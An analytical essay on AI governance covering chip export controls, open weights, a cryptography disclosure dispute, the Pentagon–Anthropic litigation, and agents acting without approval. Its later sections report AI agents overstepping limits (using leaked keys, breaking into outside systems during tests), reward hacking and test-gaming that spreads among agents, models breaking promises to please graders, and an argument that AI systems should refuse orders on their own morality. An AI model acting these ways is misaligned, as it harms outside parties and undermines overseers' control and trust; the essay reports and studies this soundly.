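The rule counts linked data centres together and covers chips that an owner later switches to serving such customers. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear the chips could be diverted. Qualifying American companies there are exempt.

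The rule thus drops the assumption that whoever possesses an object controls what it does. A Malaysian company may own the chips while a laboratory in Beijing decides what they compute. But BIS still judges a customer's purpose by its identity. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would help keep chips out of "ill-intentioned hands". Yet a Chinese hospital group training a model to detect cancer counts towards the threshold just as a military contractor does.

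Under the rule, a Chinese company can still rent fewer than about 750 chips or use unlinked data centres. It can also buy Chinese chips and keep every model it has already trained. The controls may nonetheless slow development considerably. Citing unnamed sources, The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost foreign access entirely.

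Gupta and Reddie's more basic objection is that computing power is a poor measure of danger. Ukraine's forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on cheap hardware far below any export threshold. Someone has also assembled images for training software to find radar and missile equipment on American destroyers. Chip controls cannot prevent such uses. They suited the largest general-purpose models better, although more efficient training weakens them there too.

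Gupta and Reddie also argue that officials can easily bargain away a threshold if they have never defined the harm it is meant to prevent. In January 2025, the United States announced a worldwide system of chip controls. It said in May that it would drop the system, and in December it authorised sales of powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Commercial pressure can also reverse a well-defined rule, but officials would then at least have to explain why the danger had changed.

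### Models and weights

The January 2025 system, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), had also put a new control on the closed (unpublished) weights of certain advanced models. The November 2026 rule removed that export category, so American policy now focuses more on the equipment for making models than on the models themselves. The nuclear equivalent would be to license centrifuges but have no special category for plutonium.

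China has moved towards controlling AI models. On 16 October 2026, its government published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to its list of banned and restricted exports. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the bans would cover core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and from AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or key information infrastructure.

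AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that China's draft export controls cover the deployment abroad of models containing restricted technology, but not access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests to the developer's servers. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt. In China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics says that a registration requirement would apply immediately, even to ongoing exports, but that in most cases a control would not amount to a ban.

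Chan (2026) reports in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* that Chinese officials gave the "misuse and abuse" of technology as one reason for the draft. The exemptions fit that reason poorly, because a criminal can misuse a model through an API and can misuse published weights even more easily. The draft is better suited to keeping valuable know-how and state secrets in China. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the draft as routine management of the technology trade, aimed at no particular country.

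Chinese open-weight models have become a concern for the countries that receive them. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting these models because they are cheap, capable and easy to adapt. The chairs called this a security risk that could take years to undo, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

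People sometimes describe open weights as proliferation, using the word for two different fears. One is that a dangerous ability will reach people who would abuse it. Klyman and Piliero have this fear in mind when they say that little can stop a model from spreading after its release. The other is dependence on a rival's product, which worries the House chairs more. A company that runs a Chinese model's weights on its own servers need not send data to China, but it cannot easily rule out hidden flaws from training.

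The remedies for dependence on Chinese AI models conflict with those for misuse of open models. Releasing more American open models would reduce dependence on China but would also make more capable models available to anyone. Barring Chinese models from government work would not prevent a criminal from downloading one. Nuclear non-proliferation rarely faces this conflict, because no government responds to foreign nuclear weapons by giving away its own.

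The word "proliferation" implies that any spread is harmful, which fits nuclear weapons better than AI models. Each additional nuclear-armed state creates a new danger of nuclear war, whereas most people who download a model use it for ordinary work. The case for restricting access to model weights is therefore strongest when a model has a specific ability that could cause severe harm and is not already available elsewhere. Developers can also try to leave such an ability out, as Moonshot did with hacking, but with only partial success.

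### Should AI-found weaknesses in encryption stay secret?

Governments have tried to control nuclear knowledge as well as material. American law treats nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment they exist, even if a private citizen worked them out. In 1979 the government got a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case when a newspaper published similar information. Secrecy had mixed results in wartime too. Hatz recounts how Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb. Hatz also reports that one researcher concluded that key ideas about powerful AI would leak at a similar rate.

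In December 2026, a comparable dispute arose over cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, messages and state secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic had found weaknesses in cryptography and told the US government about them. The New York Times then reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

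*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, announced no pause. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argues against slowing the research. Goldwasser supports careful disclosure, but thinks nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser and the companies both accept some secrecy about results, but disagree with the NSA's reported request to stop the search itself.

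A pause would stop the companies from discovering weaknesses that could then leak, since their own security may not be good enough to protect the findings. But a pause by two American companies would not bind researchers elsewhere. If others are likely to find the same weaknesses soon, pausing mainly deprives defenders of a warning. The argument for a pause is stronger if the companies' models are far ahead of everyone else's.

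Encryption also differs from a bomb design in that people can repair it. Users who learn that an encryption method is weak know to replace it, whereas publishing a hydrogen bomb design does not help anyone defend a city. Cryptographers also find out which codes are safe by attacking them, so safeguards that stop a model from developing attacks could hinder defenders too.

The NSA has mixed interests because it both protects American communications and breaks foreign codes. An unpublished weakness can be valuable to the agency as long as foreign governments keep using the affected method. This does not mean the agency made its request for that reason, but it is a good argument for involving people outside the agency in deciding when to disclose a weakness.

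Software researchers customarily compromise by reporting a flaw privately to the maker and publishing it after a fixed period, often 90 days. Replacing encryption across banks, phones and government systems can take years, so an encryption flaw would have to stay secret for longer and among many more organisations, which makes a leak more likely. Replacing the encryption also would not protect messages that someone had already intercepted and stored.

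## What did the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic show about tools and operators?

The NSA belongs to the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense. Earlier in 2026, the department had a dispute with Anthropic over Claude, which officials were using on classified systems. Anthropic wanted to forbid two uses of the model, while the department wanted to decide for itself how to use it, as it would with a rifle. The lawsuits that followed led an appeals court to consider how much a developer continues to influence a model after supplying it.

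### From two contract terms to two court rulings

Anthropic's contracts ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. *Anthropic and Alignment*, a Stratechery essay by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, quotes chief executive Dario Amodei's reasons for these limits. Amodei thought fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI was too unreliable to power them. On surveillance, he pointed out that officials can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine these into a picture of anyone's life. A contract allowing every lawful use might therefore allow mass surveillance.

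In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. That month American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, while officials monitoring the raid had Claude on their screens. An Anthropic official later discussed the operation with an executive at Palantir, a software contractor that supplied Claude to the government. The executive gathered that Anthropic disapproved and told the Pentagon, but Anthropic denied objecting.

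Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept an "all lawful uses" term, and that Anthropic refused on 26 February. The Pentagon had threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to remove its safeguards. Amodei called these threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

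On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department that evening. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, and the department then ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

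Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin set aside one designation on 27 August. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record as "slim". Lin found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). She wrote that the government could not impose "sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views", according to SiliconANGLE.

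On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but under Lin's ruling it cannot forbid those contractors to deal with Anthropic in their other business.

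On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

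### Does training a model count as manipulating it?

The 2018 law lets an agency exclude a supplier to reduce "supply chain risk". The law defines this as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, add harmful functions to it, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it to spy on its users or to deny or disrupt the product's operation. An obvious example is a back door that a foreign state hides in a router. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that the definition also covers a supplier that openly restricts its own product.

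His reasoning starts from how Anthropic makes Claude. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes how the company has blocked Claude from tasks such as making biological or nuclear weapons, and trains it to follow a constitution the company wrote. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. After the disagreement about the overseas operation, the department was also unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

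Katsas had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but they made no difference because, he wrote, the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The assumption that a supplier loses control of a product once the customer has it might also have helped the company. *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the court it had no access to Claude after the department deployed it, and no means of switching it off. Katsas replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

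Both claims can be true, because Anthropic was describing the copy the department already had and Katsas was describing the next one. The department could keep an old copy, whose training would not change, but within months it would be using a much weaker model than its rivals. Anthropic's influence therefore comes from the department's need for new versions. This influence works more slowly than a kill switch and could not stop an operation already under way.

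Katsas also worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. If Anthropic cannot reach the department's copy, such a shutdown would have to come from a restriction that was there from the start, and the department could test for such restrictions before relying on the model. Government lawyers doubted that testing would be enough, telling Lin that AI models were too "enormous and opaque" for the department to evaluate (Fortune, 2026). At the appeal hearing in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

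This is a serious difficulty, since no developer can list in advance everything its model will refuse. But it applies to every developer of large models, including those that accept "all lawful uses", because agreeing to a contract does not change how a model behaves. Anthropic differed from those developers in refusing to sign. The majority rejected its free-speech claim on that basis, finding that the department had excluded the company for declining an essential contract term and not for its views on regulation. The contract dispute therefore does more to explain Anthropic's exclusion than the finding about training, which explains why a model's supplier can be a risk.

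The law also requires the agency to decide that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The department might have tested a fixed version of Claude for each task, or barred it only from combat systems. The majority accepted "a clean break" instead, because examining every possible use by every major contractor would have been slow, expensive and uncertain.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

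Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had read "manipulate" too broadly. The word comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, and judges often interpret a general word in light of the words around it. Henderson concluded that it covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. She did not think Congress had meant it to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

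Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the D.C. Circuit majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although the legislative record suggests that Congress had different threats in mind. Anthropic claims in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty.

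The majority has a reasonable argument from the text, since "any person" and "otherwise manipulate" are broad phrases, and a failed operation is just as bad when the supplier meant well. But its reading could also cover much ordinary product design. For example, a company that programs its drones not to fly near airports has shaped their design to deny some uses.

Henderson's emphasis on honesty is also practical. A buyer that knows about a restriction can plan around it or buy something else, but it can't do either if the restriction is a hidden back door. The weakness in her position is that a disclosed restriction may still be unclear when it matters. Anthropic had disclosed its two limits long before the Maduro raid, but people at Palantir and the Pentagon were still unsure how the company would apply them.

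### Rifle makers and model developers

The full court could adopt Henderson's reading of "manipulate" without disturbing the finding that Anthropic influences Claude through training. That finding matters beyond procurement law because it clearly distinguishes a model from the older objects of weapons control.

If a rifle maker's contract forbade an army to use its rifles in a certain war and the army broke it, the rifles would still fire, and the maker could only sue or stop supplying parts. Anthropic can write the same kind of contract, but it also decides what to train Claude to refuse, and it can decide differently for each version. The Pentagon had Claude on its own classified systems, yet Claude's behaviour still depended partly on choices made at Anthropic. Even the world's most powerful military can therefore lawfully possess a product without fully controlling it. The reverse happens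 with rented chips, where the customer in Beijing controls hardware that somebody else owns.

Some modern weapons are more like Claude than like a rifle, because their manufacturers keep some control over them after the sale. Air forces depend on manufacturers for their fighters' software updates and spare parts, and a manufacturer that withheld them could eventually ground the aircraft. But withholding them would make the aircraft worse at every mission, whereas a developer can train a model to refuse to help with surveillance and still help with logistics.

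This influence is incomplete because developers sometimes fail to produce the behaviour they intend, so a model may refuse things that neither the developer nor the customer wanted it to refuse. The influence also largely ends if the developer publishes the weights, because the department could then choose the model's dispositions as well as its missions.

The dispute also reversed the usual roles in an end-use check. A private supplier tried to restrict how a government used its product, and the government treated the supplier as the hazard. Although Anthropic puts great effort into the character of its models, it was relying on a traditional limit on use. The Pentagon wanted a tool that would do as it was told and argued that Anthropic had given the model its own restrictions.

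### Who should set the limits?

A developer can shape a model's behaviour without having the right to overrule its customer. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, thinks that elected leaders, not corporate executives, should regulate the military. In a post that Thompson quotes, Luckey adds that people will dispute the terms of any limit. They may disagree, for example, about what counts as autonomous or whether protecting a ship during an attack is defensive. A supplier that helped settle such questions during a war would have a say in military policy.

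Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute who filed a brief supporting the department, makes a narrower argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects when a supplier of critical technology takes the business but keeps control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what capabilities they have.

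Several of Anthropic's defenders agree with much of this. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* that he would probably have refused the deal in Hegseth's place. He imagines Elon Musk reserving the right to cut off the military's Starlink satellite service if Musk judged that Congress had not authorised a war. Dean Ball, whom Noahpinion quotes, also thinks the military probably should not accept such terms. Both think the department should have cancelled the contract and bought elsewhere. They object that it also tried to damage Anthropic's other business, and Ball considers this an attack on private property.

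Few people disagree that the Pentagon was free to stop buying Claude. The harder dispute is whether a government can let a private company keep the final say over a technology as powerful as AI may become.

Thompson argues that it cannot, drawing on a comparison Amodei made in January between selling advanced chips to China and selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson takes the comparison literally. If a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the American military, he writes, the United States would have every incentive to destroy it. He concludes that Anthropic must accept a subordinate position, or the government will either destroy the company or remove Amodei. Thompson grants that current models do not rival the military, and he does not want Anthropic destroyed. He also says that his argument, unlike Luckey's, depends on what people with armies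 will tolerate rather than on a belief in democracy.

This is plausible as a prediction, but it is a weaker reason to think the Pentagon was right, since a government may have the power to do something it shouldn't do. Thompson's nuclear comparison also conflicts with his argument elsewhere in the essay that open-source AI is ultimately safer because the best defence against AI will be more AI. That reasoning would not justify distributing nuclear weapons. If AI differs enough from nuclear weapons to be released openly, it may also differ enough to be left under private companies' control.

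Noah Smith reaches a similar conclusion from the state's monopoly on force. A state that a private army could defeat could not make laws or protect anyone. Many people in the industry expect AI to become at least as powerful as a nuclear weapon, and Smith thinks a company in sole control of such a system would in effect rule the world. If several companies each had one, their chiefs would be warlords. Smith is a friend of Amodei's and dislikes Hegseth's style, but he thinks Anthropic has to submit to the state.

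Smith's argument predicts state control and also gives a reason for it, but that reason applies to whoever holds the power, whatever contracts they sign. OpenAI would be just as dangerous to the state if it built such a system after agreeing to allow every lawful use, and excluding Anthropic from the Pentagon leaves Anthropic in control of its models. The argument therefore supports public control over all the leading developers, a much bigger step than winning one contract term.

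Patel rejects the nuclear comparison. He likens AI to industrialisation, which changed the whole economy, whereas a bomb does one thing. Industrialisation also produced terrible weapons, and free societies restricted those weapons and particular uses without giving governments control of every factory. Patel adds that the Pentagon had about half a dozen other suppliers, and OpenAI's agreement on the day of the ban supports him. He concedes that if only one company could build robot armies, it would be unacceptable for that company to be private. Much of his disagreement with Thompson and Smith is therefore about how many companies will be able to build the most powerful systems, and his case would weaken if one company got far ahead of the others.

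Patel's other argument is that disobedience has prevented disasters. East German border guards did not fire on the crowds when the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, saw a warning of five American missiles, judged it false and broke protocol by not passing it on. Patel fears that an army of perfectly obedient AI systems would remove this protection, so he wants them to have a robust morality of their own. He admits that what one person considers virtue in an AI system, another may consider misalignment.

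Both of these cases turned out well, but an officer who wrongly dismissed a real attack would be remembered differently. A refusal by AI would also have larger consequences, because soldiers decide separately, while thousands of copies of one model might all refuse together. That could stop a massacre or leave a country undefended. Petrov's example supports Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons more directly than it supports giving machines consciences, because the limit keeps a person in a position to doubt the machine.

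On surveillance, Patel doubts that refusals by companies can last. He estimates what it would cost to have a cheap open model look at one frame every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million security cameras. That is about 3.15 million frames per camera each year. At 1,000 tokens a frame and 10 cents per million tokens, the annual cost is

100 million × 3.15 million × 1,000 × ($0.10 ÷ 1 million) ≈ $31.5 billion.

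Patel expects the price of a given level of AI ability to fall tenfold each year, so the same surveillance would cost about $300 million two years later. A government could then run an open model itself without needing Anthropic's permission. He still values the company's refusal because it helps establish that such surveillance is unacceptable.

Thompson is also uneasy about AI surveillance, and he and Patel both want new laws against its abuse. Patel trusts the existing laws less than Thompson does. He recalls that for years the NSA collected Americans' phone records in bulk, with secret court approval, under a law that covered records "relevant" to an investigation. A promise to stay within the law means less when officials can reinterpret the law in secret. That is a good reason to keep a contractual limit until Congress sets a clearer one. But a public statute would meet Luckey's objection,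 because elected lawmakers would have written it. It would also bind a department running an open model on its own computers, where no supplier's contract would apply.

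## What fails when a system acts without human approval?

A surveillance law can bind the officials who run a model, but they can comply only if the model does what they ask. A system acts without human approval when it takes a consequential step that no person reviewed or authorised beforehand, such as deleting a customer's records because that was the quickest way to finish a job. A drone strike that an officer confirms just before it happens does have human approval.

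An AI agent that acts without human approval works out its steps as it goes along, so nobody can review them all in advance. A landmine also goes off without anyone's approval at the time, but it does only one thing, and its maker knows what that is.

### Three cases

How well the four assumptions of weapons control hold depends on what the AI system is doing, as three cases illustrate. In the first, a user asks a chatbot to write malware, meaning software that damages computers or breaks into them. In the second, a shopkeeper asks an agent to find out what competitors charge, and the agent logs in to a competitor's private database to get the prices. In the third, a model breaks into another company's computers during training, before it has any customers.

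| Assumption | Chatbot asked for malware | Agent with a lawful goal | Model in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inert until used | Holds | Holds only until the user starts it | Fails |
| Harm passes through a person's intention | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Possession gives control | Mostly holds | Fails | Fails |
| Good and bad uses can be told apart | Often fails | Holds for the goal but not for each step | Fails, since there is no use to judge yet |

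A user asking a chatbot for malware is close to an ordinary weapons case, since the user supplies the intention and the malware does nothing until somebody runs it. The user's control is incomplete, though, because the chatbot may refuse or write code that doesn't work. The weakest assumption of dual-use reasoning here is that good and bad uses look different. A security tester might ask for the same program and, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued, the model usually cannot check the reason for the request.

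The shopkeeper would pass any background check and could truthfully write on an end-use form that the agent was for comparing prices. The agent did nothing until the shopkeeper started it, but an official who approved the purchase could not have examined a step the agent had not yet worked out. The shopkeeper also had every right to the agent but did not control it.

Something similar has happened on a larger scale. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI agents searching US federal websites in the summer of 2026 went beyond what people had asked of them. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), agents found developers' access keys online and used them to get Census Bureau data. The agents took no confidential records, so the damage was slight, but an end-use check would not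 have caught the problem.

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, rates incidents by "overreach" in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026). Overreach is how far an agent knowingly went beyond the scope and boundaries its user intended. The rating compares the agent's conduct with the user's purpose, whereas an end-use check examines only the purpose.

None of the four assumptions holds for the model in training. Reinforcement learning requires the model to attempt tasks, so it has to act before it is finished. Its developer wants only a good product. The developer also has the weights, the computers and the building, so it possesses the model more completely than any customer does, but the developer still may not be able to predict what the model will do.

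In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) argued that a capable AI system could cause harm outside the laboratory during development, so a check before release might come too late. Many proposals for AI rules resembled product safety law, under which a company builds and tests a product, then either releases it or keeps working on it. This suits a car, because a faulty brake line endangers the public only once the car is on the road.

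That was largely a prediction in 2023, but developers have since reported real cases. OpenAI paused training its most capable models in autumn 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. TechSpot also reports that another internal model published a researcher's access token, which works like a password, while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would move the main check from the point of sale to training.

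Developers also use unreleased agents for their own work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risks from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An export licence or a customer check would not apply to this internal use, because the developer never transfers the system to anyone else.

### An illustrative sum

Even a very low rate of failure can produce many harmful events if people run a system often enough. The figures in this sum are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose that people with lawful purposes start ten million agent runs a day, and that one run in 100,000 goes seriously wrong. The expected number of harmful events is

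10,000,000 × (1 ÷ 100,000) = 100 a day.

To include misuse, let *N* be the number of runs, *m* the share that ill-intentioned people start, *a* the chance that one of their runs causes harm, and *q* the chance that anyone else's run does. The daily total is then

*N* × [*ma* + (1 − *m*)*q*].

If one run in 10,000 is malicious and a tenth of those succeed, misuse adds another 100 events, for a total of about 200. Perfect user screening would reduce *m* to zero and prevent the 100 misuse events, but the other 100 would still happen. Reducing those requires making the agents fail less often, running fewer agents, or limiting the damage each failure can do.

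Real values of *q* are hard to find and vary enormously. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude might have had internet access, and found three of the incidents, or one in 47,000. It later found the fourth among transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious, which puts the rate at four in 481 million, or about one in 120 million.

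Ten million runs a day would produce more than 200 incidents daily at a rate of one in 47,000, or one incident every 12 days at one in 120 million. Neither rate describes ordinary customers' use, because the four incidents came from tests that asked Claude to hack, and the larger set included a lot of routine training.

The failure rate can also be far higher. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses an exercise in which Britain's AI Security Institute asked a model, Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. An average failure rate therefore means little without a description of what the agents were doing and what they could reach.

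The sum also treats each run as independent, but a bad update could make thousands of copies of one model fail in the same week. Agents that work together can also pick up bad behaviour from each other.

### Cheating that spreads among agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. An agent could also cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test, which the instructions prohibited.

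When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code that showed whether each submission was accepted or rejected. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

The size of the effect depended on the model. One accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, while GPT-5.6 Terra's rose less, from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases with an accepted cheat. This may not be a stable difference between companies, since Vaid cites research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model.

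Rejecting the cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated, perhaps partly because the rejected code showed them how to pass the test.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Other agents' cheating rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

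The cheating did not always continue on a second problem. Among agents that stayed in the same conversation, those that had already seen an accepted cheat broke the rule 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that had started with an empty record. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, and in the networks all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. The weights never changed in these experiments, so the cheating depended on what the agents had just read.

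No user wanted any agent to cheat, so these results are good evidence that prohibited conduct can arise without a user's intent. They are weaker evidence about how such conduct starts, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. In one experiment without a planted cheat, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. The cause was a sentence in their instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. Someone writing such a sentence at a real company would probably think it harmless.

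### Training a model to please its grader

Vaid used released models, whose training was over. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied how training can produce a model that acts against its developer's wishes. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's work, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model might learn to do what the developer intended, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Both approaches earn the same score as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so the developer can't tell from the score which one the model learned.

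The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, got around this by setting the grader against the developer. They made two copies of a model and trained both on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then measured

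grader gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it − rate when the grader favours the opposite,

with the developer always on the other side. A model that ignored the grader and followed its developer would have a negative gap.

Researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewarded honesty. The description made less difference for an early version, whose rates were 40% and 24%.

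The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any of the documents. So the invented grader did not teach it to lie, and its honesty in the other condition depended on what it had learned about the grader.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the same team's shorter account, gives a simpler example. A user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, but stray text in the request indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

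Højmark and colleagues also tested whether the documents had simply made certain behaviour more prominent. They compared authorities other than the grader, such as users and the developer, on neutral matters of coding style. Those gaps stayed small during training, while the gaps involving the grader tended to grow. The method also gave sensible results on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to reward-hack. That model's gap on one matter of style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

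These versions of o3 lacked the safety training given to the version customers used, so the result is less informative about released models. This difference matters less for harm during training, because a model that acts at that stage may also have had little safety training. Højmark and colleagues therefore want developers to check for this tendency throughout training as well as after release.

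### Are the tests too artificial?

Researchers built these situations to produce failures. Vaid supplied a test that no honest program could pass, and Højmark and colleagues trained models on false documents. Anthropic advises caution about the rates it reports from its own searches for bad behaviour, because it was deliberately looking for interesting failures and often tailored the scenarios to particular models. Whether such a failure matters in practice also depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise outside a test.

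This is a good reason not to treat 94% or 87% as the failure rate of agents at work. But artificial tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Højmark and colleagues found that some models recognised their experiment as a test and sided with the user because they reasoned that graders would reward it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the alignment tests that companies report. A good score therefore may not show that a model behaves well.

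The incidents in which models affected outsiders also can't be dismissed as artificial. The British exercise was a test, but it affected real people and organisations. A sceptic can still argue that such events are rare in ordinary use, and the scan of 481 million transcripts gives that claim some support.

### Who chose the goals and permissions?

Another reply is that human choices or errors contributed to every one of these incidents. In the British exercise, testers deliberately gave the model internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off. In the four earlier incidents, the evaluators told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. If Claude believed the outside computers were part of the simulation, its break-ins were closer to mistakes than to misalignment.

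The reply is right that AI systems do not act independently of human decisions. People can change what they allow these systems to do. For example, Anthropic notes that the institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. Rules for operators and developers can therefore prevent a lot of harm, even when nobody intends the harm.

People who give a model a goal and some permissions don't choose each step it takes. The British testers ran the same exercise 43 times, and the model took unsanctioned action in nine of those runs. The testers' choices made those actions possible but didn't determine them. An official who asked the testers about their intentions would have learned that they wanted to measure a model's hacking ability safely. The fact that people made the decisive choices may matter a great deal for blame, but whether screening their motives could have prevented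 the harm is a separate question.

### Can engineering limits keep an agent tool-like?

The most practical response is for operators to restrict agents as they restrict other machines. An agent that compares prices does not need to log in to anything, so its operator can block it from entering passwords. Other agents can work with read-only copies of records or a spending cap. These limits are attractive because they work without anyone judging the aims of the agent or its user.

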